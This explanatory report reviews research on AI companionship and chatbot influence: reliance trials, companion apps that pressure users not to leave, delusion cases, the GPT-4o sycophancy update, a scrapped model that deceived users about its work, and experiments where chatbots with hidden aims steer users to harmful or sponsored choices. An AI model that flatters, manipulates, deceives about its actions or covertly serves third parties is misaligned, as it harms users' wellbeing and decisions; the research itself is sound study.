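*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes how a chatbot that seems accepting and responds positively can encourage people to reveal more about themselves, which strengthens the relationship and makes them rely on the chatbot more.

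Researchers measure reliance in several ways. A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI measured, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it. Kirk and colleagues asked how sad people felt when conversations ended, and whether they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions. Sharma and colleagues had an AI model read real conversations and rate reliance from "none" to "severe", where "severe" meant that the person couldn't function without the chatbot.

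These measures show attachment to a chatbot better than they show whether it has replaced other people. A person can be sad to say goodbye to a chatbot that hasn't replaced anyone, so researchers also need to ask about contact with friends and family, as both trials did.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the MIT and OpenAI trial. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

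Most people showed little emotional dependence, with an average score of 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. The assigned conditions made small differences. At the same level of daily use, people who used the expressive voice ended up 0.11 points less dependent than those who used text, and 0.03 points less lonely on a four-point scale. People who discussed personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

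Even these comparisons don't rest purely on random assignment, because they adjust for how long people talked, which the voice affected. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text.

Loneliness fell slightly over the month across all the groups, and so did socialising with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

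The most widely repeated finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But people decided for themselves how far to exceed the five minutes, so ChatGPT may not have caused the loneliness. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT.

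Loneliness at the start of the trial strongly predicted loneliness at the end. With other factors held constant, people who began one point lonelier finished 0.88 points lonelier. People who had used companion apps before the trial also ended it more dependent on ChatGPT, so some may have formed the habit before the trial began.

Two later studies also suggest that AI can reduce human contact. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports the effects in its title. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being, though this link could also reflect which people seek out AI companions.

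Shi and colleagues also analysed the preferences of the 981 people in the ChatGPT trial. Over the month, daily conversations shifted their preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

### Wanting more and enjoying it less

Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a chatbot's warmth makes people attached to it. They had 2,028 adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. At one extreme it joked, described feelings and took a personal interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK politics. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation.

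The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the cold ones:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first conversation | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
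| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not distinguishable from zero) |

The warm versions lost most of their initial advantage because people tired of them and grew to like the cold ones more. People felt less understood as the month went on, yet their sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week. Attachment was strongest to moderately warm versions. Among the 100 commercial and open models the researchers tested, the typical one from 2025 was not far below that level of warmth.

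Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, says that people "actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less". This slightly overstates the finding, because the trial set the schedule of conversations and measured what people intended to do afterwards.

The rise in sadness is also weaker evidence of dependence than it sounds. It came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and it happened with the cold versions too. Some participants may just have been sorry to end a daily routine.

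About 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. Some people would show this pattern just from random changes in their ratings, so comparing versions of the AI is more informative. A relationship-seeking AI produced one extra case for every 23 people who used it, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

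The evidence on emotional health is clearer, because the trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects of warmth. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional-topics group was no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the politics group was slightly better off. People who had emotional conversations may therefore have missed a benefit rather than been harmed, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

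Emotional topics also increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with politics, whereas personal topics slightly reduced dependence in the ChatGPT trial. These results may be compatible, because the researchers in the ChatGPT trial gave some people set prompts, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and compared them with people who could talk about anything.

### Who gets relief from loneliness

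Chatbots can give some people short-term relief. Kirk and colleagues found that people's mood was slightly better after a conversation with a relationship-seeking chatbot than with a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, though the advantage shrank over the month. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites evidence that AI companions can ease loneliness in the moment by making people feel heard, which makes these companions especially useful to isolated people.

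But heavy use also seems riskiest for isolated people. According to the same paper, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly in people who already lack support. Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI* notes that lonely or socially anxious students were also more prone to compulsive gaming. Whether a chatbot helps an isolated person may depend on whether it fills time they would otherwise spend alone or gives them a reason to turn down an invitation.

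Users' accounts are mostly positive. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said their AI partners calmed them, supported them between therapy sessions or helped them keep taking medication. One wasn't sure whether the AI had given the right answer "or just the answer I wanted to hear", but felt it had helped a lot. These accounts can't show how people would have felt without the AI, and people who had bad experiences may have been less likely to take part.

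The month-long trials studied broad groups of people, so they could have missed a benefit for very lonely people. They also tested general-purpose models, not systems designed for therapy.

### Apps that delay the goodbye

Some companion apps make it harder to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six popular apps. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They counted replies that pressured the user to stay, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret.

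| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline rate of 37% excludes Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation. With all six apps included, the rate is 31%. The audit also doesn't show that the companies intended these replies. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai let people talk to many characters, and some of the replies may have come from a character's role.

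To find out whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Chance decided which reply they got:

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 |
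| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 |

The researchers report that engagement increased up to 14-fold. The figure is so large partly because people who got a friendly farewell did almost nothing afterwards. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer.

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither. Of the people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot.

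Guilt might matter more after months with the same companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companions make people want to give care as well as receive it. Someone who feels responsible for a companion could find "I exist solely for you" much harder to ignore than a paid participant who met it 15 minutes earlier would.

In another experiment, the needy and coercive replies made people more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. The hint didn't, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that watched only for complaints might therefore remove the clumsiest tactics and keep the most effective one.

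### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

In early 2025, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Chandra and colleagues recount from press reports that within weeks he believed he was "trapped in a false universe" and had to unplug his mind to escape. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, but he survived. Another user, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

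Chat transcripts show that both men eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering them. But recognising flattery doesn't by itself show that a belief is false, and both men continued to spiral. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, even perfectly rational users sometimes did the same.

Torres's story is a reason not to assume that only people looking for comfort are at risk, since he started with office work.

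By late 2025, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of people who became highly confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Press reports linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. These figures show that such cases occur, but not how common they are, because many people may never report what happened to them, and some of the hundreds of millions of users would have developed delusions without a chatbot.

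### What Anthropic found in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*. This is the risk that a conversation would give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations.

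The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily conversations with the first and 300,000 with the second.

Rates per conversation don't show how many people are affected. If the severe cases were spread evenly, about a fifth of people who had 300 conversations a year would encounter at least one. If a few people accounted for most of them, the share would be far smaller. The researchers couldn't tell which was closer to the truth because they didn't follow users from one conversation to the next.

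Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. It was also more common when users seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude or reliant on it. But the same model rated both the users' state and the risk, so part of the link could come from a tendency to rate conversations with vulnerable people as riskier.

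Most people who relied on Claude moderately or severely still had some human support, but about a quarter had lost or rejected it. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The woman could feel the same regret if she sent her colleague a message in words she would never have chosen.

Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. But they rated conversations below average when they had acted on Claude's words in ways that conflicted with their values, perhaps because they had seen the consequences.

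In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the warning signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude's behaviour may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

### Newer models and younger users

The evidence on newer models is limited. In the five-minute conversations that Shi and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, had much the same effects as GPT-4o. But both month-long trials used models from 2024, and a newer model could be better at detecting distress or at keeping people attached.

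Even less is known about children and teenagers, since the experiments described here studied adults. Kirk and colleagues cite a report that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions. The closest evidence is Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a UK survey of people aged 18 to 24. Two in five had used a companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, but only one in four trusted companions "completely" or "quite a bit". Young people may therefore turn to a chatbot for comfort without trusting it very much.

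## Whose purposes can an answer serve?

An answer can serve the person who asked, but also the company that built the model, the business that deployed it, an advertiser, or someone promoting a cause or a fraud. The reader often can't tell whose purposes it serves. In one experiment, most people chose a product that researchers had secretly told a chatbot to promote, and fewer than a quarter noticed any bias.

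### One question and the parties behind the answer

Suppose the woman whose colleague presented her work starts sleeping badly and asks a chatbot, "Which fitness tracker under $100 would help me sleep?" The most useful answer might be that a tracker records sleep without improving it, and that she should see a doctor if the problem lasts. But other parties may prefer a different answer:

| Party | What it may want | How it could affect what she reads |
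|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Approval, repeat use, a good reputation | Trains the model towards answers that users rate highly |
| Business that deploys the model | Sales of its own products | Gives a pharmacy's chatbot hidden instructions to mention its sleep tablets |
| Advertiser | Her attention while she is choosing | Pays for its tracker to appear next to the answer or inside it |
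| Political actor | Distrust of an institution | Fills the web pages a chatbot searches with claims that health officials hide the risks of sleeping pills |
| Fraudster | Her money or card details | Sets up an online shop selling a cheap tracker that doesn't exist |
| Someone she knows | A sale or a favour | Has an AI write her a caring message about a supplement he sells |

Several of these parties can affect the same answer, and their interests may conflict. A developer that cares about its reputation has good reason to keep the fraudster's shop out of its chatbot's recommendations. A political actor can also run its own chatbot, like the ones researchers used to shift voters' opinions.

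The message from her acquaintance is different because she knows who sent it and can ask what he wants. But she has lost a clue to how much he cares. A long, thoughtful message used to be some evidence that the sender had taken trouble over it.

### What people intend and what training produces

A model can also have tendencies that none of these parties wanted. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

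OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed.

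The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the users' reactions. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

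OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to let problems such as deception block a launch even when user ratings look good. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there wanted the model to flatter people, and the company's written guidelines discouraged it. The tendency came from training, but people decided what to reward and released the update despite the testers' doubts. OpenAI is therefore responsible for the result even if it didn't intend it.

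In a more recent case, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). This deception is harder to explain by anyone's motives, since it is unclear who would gain from it.

So when the woman asks who profits from an answer, she may find a commercial motive but will miss a tendency like this. Even a well-trained model can give her slanted advice if a business instructs it to.

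### Advertising and purchases in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier objected to the idea, as The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* notes. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads had drawn more than 100,000 advertisers so far and covered 89 countries.

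OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to other ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what someone wants over several messages and runs the auction between advertisers. Advertisers don't see the conversations, only totals such as the number of clicks. Users can turn off personalisation, and the more expensive subscriptions had no ads when the test began.

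OpenAI promises to label ads, keep them visually separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. During the test, it also excluded ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Under that rule, the woman might have seen an ad if the system classified her question as shopping, but not if it classified it as health.

The information that helps a chatbot give good advice also helps an advertiser. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) tells advertisers that people explain to ChatGPT what they want, what matters to them and what constraints they face. The company also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. It still promises to keep ads separate from answers, but users may find the two harder to tell apart if ads become more conversational.

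Personal agents, which carry out tasks for their users, can also make the purchase. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, became available on its $20-a-month plan on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user has connected. An agent like this can work for the customer against the seller. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a Dot detects that a television the user bought has become $300 cheaper and requests a refund once the user approves.

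Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* that Gemini can operate food and taxi apps, although the user confirms the order.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta plans to make money from its agent, Muse, in a different way, by charging businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. This could also give Meta more influence over which sellers people find. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse by late October, and shopping was its most common use, with an average purchase of over $200.

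At launch, Meta said that Muse had no ads and that conversations with it wouldn't reach the company's advertising systems. Constantin points out in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026) that this is a policy rather than a technical limit. Meta has promised a version of Muse that would prevent the company from seeing what happens inside it.

A sales fee gives a company a reason to prefer some answers even without ads. At a hypothetical rate of 3%, Meta would earn $2.70 from a $90 tracker, $6 from a $200 tracker, and nothing from advice to see a doctor. Muse may not push expensive trackers, since Meta could lose customers if it did, but the woman would have no easy way to tell whether it did.

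### What a hidden aim does to advice

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when an AI system secretly works against the person it is advising. They asked 233 people to imagine having a particular problem and to rate four possible solutions. Participants then talked with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the solutions again.

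Some of the problems were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug. One product suited the user's needs and budget. The others were a cheap one that resembled a scam, an overpriced one with unnecessary features, and one with a low initial price but continuing fees. The emotional problems included a conflict with a friend and criticism at work. The best solution was to deal with the problem constructively, while the others were to avoid it, vent or blame oneself.

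A neutral version of the chatbot had instructions to help the user. Another had a hidden aim of steering the user towards one of the harmful options, and a third had the same aim plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one:

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
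| Financial: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful financial choices, at 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the hidden aim.)

The list of tactics made little difference to what people chose, so a business that wants to steer its customers may only need to tell the model what to sell. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that more manipulation didn't reliably lead to more influence.

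Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were easier to sway about money than about emotional problems, perhaps because they trust AI to be objective about numbers. But even with the neutral chatbot, people made more harmful choices in the financial problems than in the emotional ones. Giving the chatbot a hidden aim raised the rate of harmful choices by 33 percentage points in the financial problems (27 using the abstract's figures) and 30 in the emotional ones. The evidence that people are easier to manipulate about money is therefore weak.

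Most people found even the manipulative chatbots helpful. In comments on the financial problems, 13% of those whose chatbot had a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose chatbot also had the tactics. For the emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious.

The products had no brands, the problems were imaginary and nobody lost any money, so people may have been less careful than they would be in real life. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to exploit.

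### Sponsored recommendations

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a choice with real consequences. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search engine, and others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated about a fifth of the books on display as sponsored:

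| How people looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

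The detection score measures how accurately people identified the sponsored books, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot promoted books without a label, only 22% of people noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it favoured, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias at all.

Listing sponsored books first in the chat made no clear difference to people's choices compared with the search engine. Their choices changed a lot only when the chatbot argued for those books. If OpenAI keeps its promise that ads don't influence answers, this experiment gives little reason to expect its ads to have such a large effect.

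Disclosure appeared to help only modestly, if at all. With the warning and labels, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Given the margins of error, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. Even a 12-point fall would undo only about a third of what the promotion added. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one.

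The labels showed people which books were sponsored, but not how the chatbot treated the others. It described sponsored books at much greater length and was more likely to add warnings about the alternatives. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more to play down the others. In the labelled version, it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The researchers had told the chatbot what to promote but hadn't specified these techniques.

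The detection score in the labelled version may be low partly because some people noticed the labels but thought a chatbot that openly labels its sponsors isn't biased.

The promotion also did participants little obvious harm. They were about as likely as search users to keep their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead. Once they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1 point among search users. The catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites, so a sponsored book could easily be a good choice. A bad recommendation for a medicine or a loan could do much more damage.

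Companies may be tempted to make ad labels less obvious. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people respond to ads in different parts of an answer, notes that an ad inside the answer may read more smoothly without a label but feel intrusive with one. In a small survey of 48 people described in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65% considered ads in AI answers unacceptable. One respondent worried that "due to our trust in AI, we often fail to notice their existence".

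### Why it is hard to be wary of a machine

People have plenty of practice dealing with salespeople. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, use the term *persuasion knowledge* for what a person knows about who is trying to influence them, why and how. They argue that recognising a tactic changes its meaning. If a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket suits him, he may take it as a compliment until he remembers that the assistant earns commission.

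Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) describe a broader set of defences in *Epistemic Vigilance*. People learn much of what they know from others, who may be mistaken or dishonest, so they need ways to avoid being misled. Epistemic vigilance means checking whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what one already knows. It doesn't require constant suspicion, since people can trust a friend and still notice when she has a reason to lie.

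Both defences are harder to use with a chatbot because it has no obvious stake in the answer. It earns no commission, and the companies that might gain aren't visible in the conversation. Sabour and colleagues argue that consumers expect advertisers to have a commercial motive but mostly see an AI assistant's recommendations as unbiased. The participants who found political messages more acceptable from AI also thought the AI wasn't trying to persuade them.

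Past experience can mislead people too. If a chatbot has answered 50 of the woman's questions honestly, she has good reason to think it competent. But a business could give it hidden instructions that apply only to fitness trackers, and her earlier questions wouldn't have revealed them. She asked about trackers because she doesn't know much about them, so she also can't easily check the answer.

Salvi and colleagues expect that users may become better at spotting promotion as they get used to AI systems that sell things, which would make the promotion less effective. But if people become suspicious of every answer, they will also reject good advice from chatbots that have no hidden aim.

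### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by AI. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if all of the following are true:

- The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
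- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Another ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. This ban also applies only if the system materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The list doesn't include loneliness, grief or exhaustion, which can also make people easier to influence.

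Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A company can break these rules without intending to harm anyone. According to European Commission guidelines from February 2025, the ban on manipulation can also cover techniques that a system learned in training without anyone intending it. That could matter in a case like GPT-4o, but a regulator would still have to show the other conditions were met, including significant harm.

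The harm threshold probably excludes most bad shopping advice. If a chatbot deceives the woman into buying a $150 tracker when a $90 one would do, she loses $60, which is unlikely to count as significant harm. The case would be much stronger if the chatbot talked her out of seeing a doctor about a serious illness so it could sell her sleep tablets. Under the Act's introductory text, ordinary advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation if it complies with other laws.

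Those other laws fill some of the gap. EU consumer law bans misleading commercial practices, including presenting paid promotion as independent content, and a practice can break the law without causing significant harm. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A real shop that used the unlabelled chatbot from the e-book experiment would probably break such rules.

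The same shop might be able to comply by adding labels, even though more than half the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest going further, for example by requiring companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial aims or to let independent auditors examine a chatbot's hidden instructions.

### When the company's interests are also the user's

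Developers can reply that they do best when their users do. People have little reason to return to a chatbot that gives bad advice, and a subscription has to seem worth paying for. OpenAI also argues that ads help pay for free access and can show people useful products they might not have found otherwise. It says its guiding priority is protecting users' trust.

The GPT-4o episode partly supports this reply. The flattery was obvious and embarrassing, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The e-book experiment also suggests that companies risk losing trust if people discover a chatbot has been steering them.

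But users often prefer a chatbot that flatters them, so their loyalty is an unreliable sign that it is helping them. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne cites the MIT researcher Raphaël Raux, who says developers reveal little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether their changes help. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about how users feel, but it can't show that the answers are independent. In the e-book experiment, people who used the chatbots that promoted sponsored books were more satisfied than those who used the search engine.

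A company's interests are most likely to match the user's when the user can eventually tell whether the advice was good. The woman will know within days if her new tracker is uncomfortable, and she may blame the chatbot that recommended it. She is much less likely to find out that she didn't need a new tracker.

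## Do warnings, knowledge or habits protect people?

Some protections work, but each seems to work only against certain kinds of influence. In recent experiments, people who learned that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them changed their opinions much less, while learning only that it was an AI made no detectable difference. Warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in a chatbot but didn't change how they judged their own conflicts. The evidence on self-knowledge comes from research on advertising, and most of the evidence on habits comes from tasks that have a right answer.

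### Labels that people believe and ignore

The simplest protection is a label saying that an AI wrote something. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see a label naming an expert AI model as the author, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label.

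The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Adding an AI label changed this effect by only 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way, even though 95% of the people who saw the label believed it.

People can believe a label and still see no reason to change their minds. These messages argued from evidence and expert opinion, and the arguments were equally good whoever wrote them. Readers could tell from the label who wrote a message, but not whether it left anything out. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured some readers as much as it put off others.

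Some earlier research seemed more favourable to AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a person. But people can rate an argument as weak and still be swayed by it, so these ratings don't reliably measure attitude change.

### Revealing what the chatbot is trying to do

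An AI label adds even less in a conversation with a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some saw no label. Others saw a card before the chat, and a banner throughout it, saying that they were talking to an AI. For a third group, the card also explained that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and hide this aim, and it included the instructions.

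| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

In every group, 98 to 99% of people knew they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. Prior knowledge can't explain the result from Gallegos and colleagues, since only 31% of their readers without a label thought an AI had written the message. But the labels in both experiments left out what the AI was trying to achieve.

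People who learned the chatbot's aim said they had argued back more, and were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. They also wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so they weren't just ending the conversation early. This fits Friestad and Wright's account of persuasion knowledge. However, the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Learning that a chatbot has been told to conceal something may be alarming in itself.

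Even a general warning can help. For *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that usually argued against their views. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

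The warnings reduced the shift in people's opinions by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no clear difference.

"About half" may overstate the benefit. The average reduction was about 2 points out of 100, and the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, which would make the reduction closer to a quarter. The two calculations probably differ because they weight the experiments and topics differently.

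These results make it harder to explain why warnings failed in the autocomplete experiment, since the warning that worked here was also general. Perhaps people in a debate can argue back once they become suspicious, whereas someone using autocomplete sees the argument as a way to finish her own sentence. No experiment seems to have compared the two situations directly.

### Why warnings about flattery do less

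In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about a chatbot that takes the user's side. The 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified. One group saw no banner, and a second saw one that only identified the chatbot as an AI. A third group read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth also read that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

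Both banners warning about flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot. They also made it seem less objective and reduced people's interest in using it again. But people who read them felt about as right as those who saw no banner, and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The margin of error still allows for a small reduction in how right people felt, of up to a fifth of a standard deviation.

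The researchers suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings didn't reduce. People may also accept that flattery affects others while doubting that it affects them.

Another possible reason is that discounting a flatterer doesn't give people a different view. If the woman whose colleague presented her work ignores what a chatbot says, she is left with her own opinion that he stole it, whether the chatbot agreed with her or argued against her. To correct for the flattery, she would need to know what the chatbot had left out, and a warning can't supply that information. Even the informed users simulated by Chandra and colleagues, who were ideal reasoners, sometimes failed to correct for it.

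### Learning how the machine works

Knowing how a language model learns might help people resist it. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Train Yourself as an LLM* by assigning 274 Americans to one of two short lessons. One group watched a video about the history of AI. The other spent about 15 minutes on LLMimic, a game in which they played a model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers, and chose between replies according to a reward model.

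Each person then talked to a chatbot in one of three situations:

- a charity appeal for Save the Children
- a chatbot that tried to get money out of them by any means
- a hotel booking service that promoted certain hotels as "Featured"

The researchers counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose the promoted hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 0.58 times as high for people who had played the game as for those who had watched the video (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). The chatbot that asked for money persuaded 32% of the video group. If the same odds ratio applied there, the game would lower that figure to about 22%, although the confidence interval allows for anything from 14% to just under 32%.

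Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, so greater distrust doesn't explain the difference between them. The game raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted persuasion.

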